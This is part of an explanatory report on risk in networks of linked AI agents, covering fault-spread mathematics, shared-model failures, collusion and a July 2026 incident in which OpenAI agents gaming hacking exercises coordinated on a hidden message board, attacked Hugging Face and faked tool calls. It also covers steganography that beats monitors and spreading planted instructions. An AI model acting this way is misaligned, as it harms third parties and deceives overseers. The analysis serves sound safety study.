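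#### Spare providers and faster repair

Links can also make a job more reliable. If the travel company's agent can switch between two fare databases that fail independently, it is left without a working one only 0.01² = 0.0001 of the time. With a spare like this for each of the ten services, the job works 99.9% of the time. A shared protocol makes spares easier to add, because the second database needs no connector of its own.

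Spares help less when they tend to fail together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models shared failure among agents by supposing that with probability ρ they all have the same outcome, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. For two databases that are each down a fraction q of the time, this gives

P(both down) = ρq + (1 − ρ)q²

With q = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, both databases are down about 0.31% of the time, roughly thirty times as often as if they failed independently. The ten-service job then works 97% of the time instead of 99.9%. This may be optimistic, because when a popular provider fails, all its customers may switch to the same spare and overload it.

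Faster repair also increases availability. A service that runs for 99 hours between failures and takes an hour to fix is available 99% of the time. If engineers cut the repair to half an hour, availability rises to 99.5%, and a chain of ten such services works 95% of the time instead of 90%. Tracing calls across companies could save that half-hour if the companies agree to share the traces.

### When a fault spreads from node to node

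Epidemiologists have worked out when a disease dies out or spreads through a network of contacts, and the same calculation can describe faults. Let k be the number of links a node has, and let T be the chance that a faulty node passes the fault over a given link. Assume for now that links join nodes at random and that faults can cross them in either direction.

1. Follow a randomly chosen link to the node at its end. A node with 22 links is eleven times as likely to be there as a node with 2. The chance of arriving at a node with k links is therefore proportional to k·p(k), where p(k) is the share of nodes with k links.
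2. The fault has used one of that node's links to arrive, so k − 1 remain.
3. The average number of remaining links is Σk(k − 1)p(k) / Σk·p(k), which equals (E[k²] − E[k]) / E[k].
4. The fault crosses each of them with probability T, so a newly faulty node passes it on average to this many others:

R = T(E[k²] − E[k]) / E[k]

If R is below 1, each round of failures is smaller than the last on average, and the outbreak dies out. If R is above 1, an outbreak can reach a substantial share of even a very big network. Newman derives this threshold in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, along with the average size of an outbreak below it, 1 + T·E[k] / (1 − R).

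The table applies the formula with T = 0.2. In a Poisson network, every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link, so most nodes have close to the average number of links. For this network, (E[k²] − E[k]) / E[k] equals the mean number of links per node.

| Network | Mean links | Average remaining links | R | Share of nodes in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | No large outbreak |
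| Poisson | 8 | 8 | 1.6 | About 64% |
| 95% of nodes have 2 links, 5% have 22 | 3 | 8.33 | 1.67 | About 15% |

In the Poisson network with mean 3, an outbreak reaches 2.5 nodes on average, including the one where it began. With a mean of 8, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the nodes, where S = 1 − e^(−1.6S), which gives 64%. A single faulty node chosen at random also has a 64% chance of starting a large outbreak; otherwise, the fault dies out early by chance.

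The third network has the same average number of links as the first but is well above the threshold, because E[k²] is 28. Its hubs, the nodes with 22 links, are likely to catch the fault and can pass it to many others. Large outbreaks become possible once T exceeds 0.12, compared with 0.33 in the Poisson network with the same mean. But the outbreak is much smaller than in the Poisson network with mean 8, even though R is slightly higher. It reaches about 76% of the hubs but only 12% of the other nodes, because each of those has only two links through which to catch the fault.

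The 2014 review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* reports that in some still more unequal networks, the threshold falls towards zero as the network grows. Even a fault that rarely crosses a link could spread widely in a large enough network of that kind.

Unequal networks are also easier to protect, if someone knows where the hubs are. In the third network, making the 5% of nodes that have 22 links each immune to the fault cuts R from 1.67 to about 0.13. Making the same number of randomly chosen nodes immune cuts it only to about 1.58.

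#### Where agents differ from the model

The formula assumes a large network with random wiring, in which a node's neighbours are rarely linked to each other. Companies in one industry often share partners, so real networks are probably more clustered. The formula also assumes that a node can't catch the same fault again after a repair. If someone cleans up an agent without fixing the underlying weakness, the agent could catch the fault repeatedly.

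The standard model also assumes that the fault crosses each link independently and with the same probability. But an agent that runs for a week before anyone notices the fault has more time to pass it to all its partners than one that stops within an hour, so an agent's transmissions tend to succeed or fail together. Hiraoka and Saramäki (2026) set out the conditions under which the standard model is exact in *Disentangling epidemics and percolation*, and conclude that real epidemics rarely meet them. When those conditions aren't met, the chance that an outbreak takes off can differ from the share of nodes it reaches, whereas the standard model gives one number for both.

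The direction in which a fault spreads matters most for agents. A poisoned tool result passes from a provider to its caller, while an instruction planted in a request passes from the caller to the provider. Suppose a thousand agents rely on one model provider, and a certain fault passes only from a provider to its users. A fault at the provider can reach all thousand agents, but a fault in one agent can't reach the other 999 through the provider. The undirected formula would wrongly count those 999 agents as reachable through the provider.

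For one-way faults, the formula needs two counts for each node: a, the number of links over which it can catch the fault, and b, the number over which it can pass the fault on. The condition for a large outbreak becomes

T·E[ab] / E[a] > 1

A hub raises this figure only if it both picks up the fault and passes it on. The travel company's agent does both, because it reads hotel listings and sends messages to many assistants. A server that only returns exchange rates doesn't relay planted text from its callers, no matter how many callers it has.

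### Common shocks and shared models

Suppose a thousand companies use assistants that run on the same model but aren't linked to one another, and each assistant fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten assistants fail on a typical day. If every failure comes from the shared model, all thousand fail together on about one day in a hundred, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a travel company that can rebook ten stranded customers by phone can't rebook a thousand.

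The effect shows up in the variance of the average loss. Suppose each of n agents has a loss with variance σ², and the losses of any two agents have correlation ρ. The average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², so

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

As n grows, σ²/n approaches zero and the rest of the variance approaches ρσ², so adding agents averages out their separate mistakes but not the ones they share. With ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.19σ² for ten agents and still 0.101σ² for a thousand. With ρ = 0, it would be 0.001σ² for a thousand.

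*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) explains why errors have a positive correlation, ρ, among agents on one base model. Each agent's error has a part that comes from the model, with variance σ_b², and a part of its own, with variance σ_ξ². The correlation is the model's share of the total variance, σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_ξ²). The errors are correlated even if the agents never exchange a message. A bad update or a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules) affects every agent on that model.

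Most of this risk therefore exists before the assistants are linked. Linking them adds to it by removing people who might catch a shared mistake before an assistant acts on it. The protocols can also introduce new shared components, such as a common SDK.

Correlation also limits what a company gains by having several agents check each other's work. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the number of independent agents that would be as informative as n correlated ones:

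n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ can never provide more evidence than 1/ρ independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred agents that all approve a booking provide less evidence than two independent reviewers would.

#### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using a different model from the ones its partners use may lower ρ less than an employer hopes, because different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.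 Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen independently, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although the firms exchanged no information. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be error.

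Measurements like these depend on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models can agree more than chance would suggest just because both fail the hard questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports high correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of that correlation comes from the events, because the errors are measured against outcomes that nobody could fully predict. If an event had a 70% chance of happening, two perfect forecasters would both say 70%, and both would be off by the same amount whether or not it happened.

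The leaderboard result is better evidence that choosing another provider gives only partial protection, although it comes from models that are now old. It is also about wrong answers, not outages. Two providers can train similar models but run them in separate data centres. A spare provider would then protect well against an outage but poorly against a misreading that both models share.

Individual employers have little reason to make the system more varied. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off through correlated failures. An employer that picks a less accurate model bears the loss of accuracy itself, while most of the benefit goes to others.

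### The Federal Reserve economists' model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 22 August 2026) puts common shocks and contagion into one framework and examines how the risk of a fleet of agents differs from the risk of one. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own, and the monograph is preliminary.

They measure bad outcomes by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In their example, a fault in the shared model strikes in 3% of periods and costs each agent one unit. Ordinary, independent losses average 0.15. The expected loss per agent is therefore 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The worst 5% of periods include every period with a shared fault, so for a large fleet the average loss in them is

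0.03 / 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75

The figure stays near 0.75 however many agents the fleet adds. Without the shared fault, it would fall to 0.15.

If half the agents use a second model whose faults are independent and equally frequent, the average loss in the worst 5% of periods falls only from 0.75 to about 0.66. Faults hit the whole fleet in 0.09% of periods instead of 3%, but they hit half the fleet in almost 6%. The second model therefore helps much more when the main concern is losing every agent at once.

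For contagion, Nagaraj and Lee use a Poisson network and find the same threshold as in the table above. With R = 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet. If the operator splits the fleet into 16 isolated segments, an outbreak that starts in one segment reaches at most 5% of the fleet. Simulations match both results closely, but they use the same assumptions as the formulas, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real agents behave this way.

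The economists call the monograph's numerical parameters "illustrative" and calibration the central open problem. They expect a threshold to exist in networks of other shapes, but not necessarily at the same value. The monograph shows that if agents share a serious fault, adding more agents won't dilute it, but it doesn't estimate how often such faults occur. That is typical of the field. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe research on such risks as only beginning and work from invented scenarios themselves.

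### Cutting, slowing and stopping links

#### Segmentation

The 5% cap holds for a fault that starts in one place. An attacker who plants the same instruction in all 16 segments can still reach 80% of the fleet, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. Segmentation also doesn't contain the damage from a bad update to a model that all the segments use.

In another respect, the cap is too pessimistic, because it assumes that each agent keeps the same number of links after the split, all inside its own segment. If an operator divides a Poisson network into two random halves and deletes the links between them, each agent loses about half its links. R then falls from 2 to 1, and large outbreaks stop. The operator also loses the use of those links, including access to any spare providers in the other half.

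Cutting technical links may not be enough if agents in different segments can still send each other messages. In the monograph's example, a compromise spreads through shared tools and passwords with R = 0.8, which is below the threshold. Agents can also persuade one another to take harmful actions, which adds 0.4. At the combined value of 1.2, an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet, although a security team that checked only the technical links would have found them safe. The two values can be added only if a persuaded agent can then spread the fault by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the fleet stays below the threshold.

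An operator can choose segments by which agents have contact with outsiders instead of by size. *Household Bubbling Strategies for Epidemic Control and Social Connectivity* (Valdez and Peressutti, 2026) examines which households could safely merge during a lockdown. Pairing households with at most one working member best balanced infection risk against social contact, because members who stay at home don't carry the disease to other households. By analogy, a travel company could let its internal agents work together freely and restrict the few that exchange messages with other firms.

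#### Rate limits

A limit on how many messages an agent can send reduces T. Suppose each message from a faulty agent has a 1% chance of passing on the fault, and the agent sends 22 messages over each link before someone stops it. Then

T = 1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.2

Halving the number of messages to 11 lowers T to about 0.105. In the Poisson network with mean 8, R falls from 1.6 to 0.84, so large outbreaks are no longer possible. Halving the time until someone notices would have the same effect if the message rate stayed the same.

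The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to each link or to the whole agent. With a limit per link, an agent with 22 partners can still send eleven times as many messages as one with two. Newman finds that a disease can't cause an epidemic on any of the networks in the model if its chance of crossing a link is inversely proportional to the infected person's number of contacts. A cap on an agent's total outgoing messages would have a similar effect if it were tight enough that a faulty agent passed the fault to fewer than one other on average. A cap that tight could hurt the travel company's business, because its agent has legitimate reasons to contact many hotels.

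Rate limits do little against a fault that almost always crosses in the first message.

#### Circuit breakers and warnings

A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a service when something looks wrong, for example after five errors in a minute, and later lets a few through to check whether the service has recovered. During an outage, it keeps callers from waiting and prevents repeated requests from flooding the failing service. It can also stop a compromise from spreading if it is triggered by a sign of one, such as a sudden rise in requests for calendar data.

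The breaker has to trip before the damage is done. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of monitoring can replace prevention against irreversible events, because the action is over before anyone can respond. This follows largely from their assumption that an irreversible action is one later controls can't affect. Their result also concerns whether such an event ever happens, rather than how many occur. A breaker that trips after ten fraudulent payments doesn't recover them, but it can still prevent the eleventh. The employer could also hold large payments for a day, which would make some irreversible actions reversible.

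Breakers can also cause failures. If many companies use the same trigger, one false alarm could lead all of them to cut off the travel company within minutes.

Shared warnings work in a similar way and depend on links. Suppose the first company to notice a planted instruction warns the others, and a randomly chosen half of the agents block the instruction before it reaches them. In the Poisson network with mean 8, this cuts R from 1.6 to 0.8. Unlinked companies could send such warnings by email, but probably too slowly to stop a fault that spreads in seconds. Agents that receive a warning need to check who sent it, or an attacker could use a false warning to shut down an honest supplier.

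### Measuring T and k

Nobody can yet say whether any real network of agents is above the threshold. An operator could count its own links from gateway logs and configuration files. But R depends on E[k²], and a small sample can miss the nodes that contribute most to it. In the network where 5% of nodes have 22 links, a random sample of 20 nodes has a 36% chance of containing no hub. The operator would then conclude that every node has two links and estimate R at 0.2, when it is 1.67. For one-way faults, the operator would also need to know how many of the nodes that catch a fault can pass it on.

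Estimating T requires records of failed transmissions as well as successful ones, but incident reports rarely include the agents that received a planted instruction and ignored it. A company could test this by sending harmless marked instructions between copies of its agents and counting how many get through. If 20 of 100 got through, a 95% confidence interval for T would run from about 0.12 to 0.28. In a Poisson network with mean 8, R would lie between about 1.0 and 2.2, so even this test would barely show whether large outbreaks were possible. Success rates from published attacks can't replace these missing records, because the researchers chose the agents and settings, and T differs between faults.

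Common shocks are harder to measure because they are rare. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a fleet's whole history may contain one such event or none. They recommend keeping a register of which agents share a model, prompts, tools or credentials. This at least shows which agents would be exposed.

When several agents fail, an operator can't tell from the total number of failures whether a fault spread between them or struck them together. The order and timing of the failures help, as does checking whether unlinked agents on the same model failed too. A more reliable method is to vary something on purpose, such as by giving a new model version to a random half of the agents. If only those agents fail, the update is the likely cause. If failures also rise among agents that kept the old version but are linked to updated ones, the fault is probably spreading.

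## How linked agents come to act together or against one another

Linked agents can also produce bad outcomes when nobody attacks them and every part works. Suppose the travel company's agent has booked the employee's flight home for 11 December and asks the hotel's agent for a room on "9-10 December", meaning the nights of the 9th and the 10th. The hotel's agent reads this as arrival on the 9th and departure on the 10th, and books one night, so the employee has no room on the 10th. This happens even though both agents followed A2A correctly and were trying to book her the room she needed.

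In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "miscoordination" for cases where agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together. They use "conflict" for cases where the agents' objectives only partly overlap and the outcome could have been better for one agent without being worse for any other. Conflict in this sense doesn't require hostility. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually secret and at someone else's expense, such as two hotels keeping their prices high together. It is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't.

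Linking agents should make miscoordination rarer. A hotel's agent, for example, can ask whether a guest wants one night or two, and neither side has a reason to lie. Communication helps less in a conflict, where each agent may gain by misleading the other, and it can make collusion easier.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to follow American driving rules, which require cars to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another to follow Indian rules, which require the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without this training. The failures came from the conflicting rules, and the cars could probably have prevented many of them by agreeing on a side if they had had time to exchange messages.

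### Two assistants and too few rooms

Suppose two employees of different companies need a room in Lisbon on the same nights, and only a few good ones are left. Each has an assistant that can either book one room or hold several and cancel the spares later. Holding several is worth 20 euros to the assistant's own user, who gets more choice, but costs the other user 50 euros because the good rooms are gone. If each assistant books one room, each trip is worth 100 euros to its user. The table gives the first user's result, then the second's:

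| | Second assistant books one | Second assistant holds several |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant books one | 100, 100 | 50, 120 |
| First assistant holds several | 120, 50 | 70, 70 |

The first assistant gets its user 20 euros more by holding several rooms, whatever the second assistant does. The same is true for the second, so both hold several and each user ends up with 70 euros instead of 100, even though each assistant served its user faithfully. If holding several rooms gains an assistant's own user g and costs the other user h, this happens whenever 0 < g < h, and each user loses h − g.

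Without links, the employees would face the same temptation, but holding rooms would take work. If phoning the hotels takes an employee 30 euros' worth of time, a gain of 20 isn't worth it, and both users keep their 100. A linked assistant can do it in seconds for almost nothing. Hammond and colleagues give a similar example, in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town and lets its user decide later.

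If both assistants run on the same model, they will probably make the same choice, which leaves only the two equal outcomes in the table. Some decision theorists argue that each assistant should then book one room, because its choice is evidence of what the other will do. But the two copies could also make the same choice by both holding several rooms.

Language models have often failed at this kind of problem. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the incentive to take too much would remain.

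### An experimental market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents represented invented customers and businesses. In one case, a customer wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating. Her assistant searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with some of their agents, received priced proposals and paid for one. The researchers used one market of 33 customers and 99 businesses and another of 100 customers and 300 businesses, and ran each experiment five times. The models, all now at least a year old, included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models.

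They scored each purchase by the customer's gain:

U = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to her, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. P is the price she pays. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything she asked for and 0 otherwise. If the items cost 20 dollars on average, a complete order at 18 dollars gains her 40 − 18 = 22 dollars. An order at 15 dollars from a restaurant without the live music she asked for loses her 15 dollars.

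When the assistants started with the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for all customers. With ordinary keyword search, they and the other commercial models did worse, but still better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. The conversations seem to have helped, because the assistants could ask about details that the rule ignored.

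In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

The assistants also accepted whichever proposal arrived first 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, only 4.5 times as often.

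The preference looks like a habit the models share, because it appeared in every model tested, regardless of developer, and no business had told its rivals or the assistants to behave this way. But the researchers didn't design the experiment to separate habits from communication, as they could have by mixing models in one market or delivering all the proposals at once. The habit also causes harm through messages, since a proposal can only arrive first if businesses are sending proposals.

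If the assistants that book hotels behave like this, a hotel gains more from a faster agent than from a better room or a lower price. Hotels could all end up competing on speed without agreeing to. Without linked agents, the employee might receive three offers by email over an afternoon and compare them in the evening. A host's developer could restore some of that chance to compare by holding all offers for ten minutes before showing them to the model.

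#### Prices that rise without an agreement

The simulated market couldn't show whether sellers learn to collude, because its agents didn't learn from earlier sales. The evidence for learned collusion comes from simpler software. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. The study found that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% at those with exactly one competitor. The researchers concluded that the algorithms, which used data such as past prices and competitors' behaviour, had learned to keep prices high.

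Rivals that see each other's prices can collude tacitly without any agent protocol. Linking their agents would also let them collude explicitly, and messages could help them settle on a price sooner. Collusion is fairly easy for petrol stations, because they sell nearly the same product at publicly posted prices. Hotels with different rooms and private discounts would probably find it harder.

### The Hugging Face incident

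The largest known case of unplanned cooperation between agents happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' ability to attack software. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The best account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

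From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The exercises' creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way, and agents stuck on those began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a service they all used to install software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

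The agents divided up the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its tasks on. The agents introduced words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but they still sometimes came into conflict. Some recruited agents that had little time left, persuading them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. METR believes these sacrifices let the group achieve things no agent could have achieved alone, but acknowledges that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents never found the general way of cheating they were looking for.

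#### Why they attacked

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the code that each exercise required as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any code obtained by cheating. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't switched on any check of the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes, without the attack.

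Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR suggests that their similarity may explain how they understood messages that were almost unreadable to people. It may also explain why so many made the same mistake about the scorer and decided to help. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR didn't investigate whether this contributed.

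Both the messages and the agents' shared habits contributed to the damage, although nobody can say how much came from each. Copies of a model can make the same bad choice separately, but these agents needed messages to pass on stolen passwords and assign work. The habit of exchanging messages also persisted after OpenAI replaced the shared service on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. Some of the new agents were exchanging messages again less than a day after they started.

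#### How far the case extends

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which excluded message boards that its agents had used in training since May. The findings on coordination are still credible because they rest on the messages themselves and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

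The conditions were unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. METR didn't test that claim, but thinks the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the actions. The models were also cheating on an impossible hacking exercise, a task that a hotel-booking agent wouldn't be given.

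The incident is evidence that communication can make agents more dangerous, but it doesn't implicate MCP or A2A in particular, because the agents built their own link and their operator thought there was none. An employer that forbids both protocols could have the same problem if its agents can all write to one shared folder. Keeping agents separate therefore requires checking every shared resource they can read and write, as well as the links set up on purpose.

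### The case for open protocols

Agents can find their own ways to communicate, which is an argument for giving them an official channel that their operators can watch. A2A messages have a known format, a sender whose login the receiver can check, and usually a task identifier. An operator can record them at a gateway and set an alarm for anything unusual, such as a booking agent that suddenly contacts fifty others. On the improvised board, the agents chose their own names and split files into hundreds or thousands of entries, so METR had to reassemble about 1.2 million entries into messages and files before it could study them.

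But agents can still use unofficial channels when they have an official one. The official channel's log would show only what agents said there, not what they said on any other board they had found. Someone also has to act on the records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

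Reading the records also takes a long time. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours to read 70,000 messages. METR gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Ordinary software could count and sort messages more easily if they were in a standard format, which would leave less of this work to a model.

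#### Agreements that agents can keep

Open protocols could also help agents cooperate in ways their users want. In the hotel example, the two assistants could agree to book one room each, but either could still gain 20 euros by breaking the agreement. If the hotels charge each assistant 25 euros for holding spare rooms, holding them loses 5 euros, so both assistants book one. A2A can transmit the terms, but someone outside the protocol has to collect the charge.

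Repeated dealings can have the same effect without a fee. Suppose that after each trip there is a probability p that the same two assistants will compete again, and that if either one breaks the agreement, both hold several rooms from then on. Keeping the agreement is worth 100 / (1 − p) over time. Breaking it is worth 120 now and 70 on each later trip, so an assistant does at least as well by keeping it if

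100 / (1 − p) ≥ 120 + 70p / (1 − p)

which simplifies to p ≥ 0.4. Each assistant must be able to recognise the other and find out that it broke the agreement. Authentication helps with the first, since an assistant that could return under a new name would have little to lose. The second is harder, because a hotel has no reason to tell one customer what another has on hold.

Hammond and colleagues think AI systems might be able to make commitments that people can't, for example by letting each other inspect their code, though they say many results in this area are still theoretical. Inspecting code conflicts with A2A's opaque execution, which lets companies keep their agents' workings private.

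The same tools can help agents collude. If two hotels' agents can recognise each other and punish a price cut, they can keep prices high by the same reasoning that keeps the assistants honest, and guests pay more. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents could also use commitments to make threats. Better ways of reaching agreements therefore benefit the parties, but not always anyone else.

### What logs show about an opaque agent

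The employer's log covers only the messages between the assistant and the travel company's agent. It can show that the assistant asked for a quiet hotel and got a noisy one, or that the assistant accepted the first offer within two seconds, but not why the travel company's agent chose that hotel.

Suppose the prices of two Lisbon hotels start to rise together. If their agents agreed on this through A2A, only the hotels have the messages, and they have good reason to keep them private. If the agents colluded tacitly, there are no messages to find. The prices could also have risen because a holiday filled both hotels or because both use the same pricing model.

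Even a complete set of messages may not reveal what agents are telling each other, because agents can hide one message inside another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with two models that are now old, in which an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 passed secret messages to another model 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the less capable GPT-3.5. The success rate rose when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked.

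Tests can reveal some things that logs can't. A regulator could have the two hotels stop their agents from communicating for a month and see whether prices still move together. If they do, the messages probably aren't keeping prices aligned, though the agents may have settled on their prices before the test. An employer has less power, but it can send the same request to several travel companies and compare the responses.

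METR could infer something about the agents' motives because OpenAI gave it their reasoning as well as their messages. Even those records were incomplete and not fully reliable, since about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked as experiments. After a similar incident involving the assistant, the travel company's agent and the hotel's agent, investigators would need internal records from three companies, and A2A doesn't require any of them to keep such records or hand them over.
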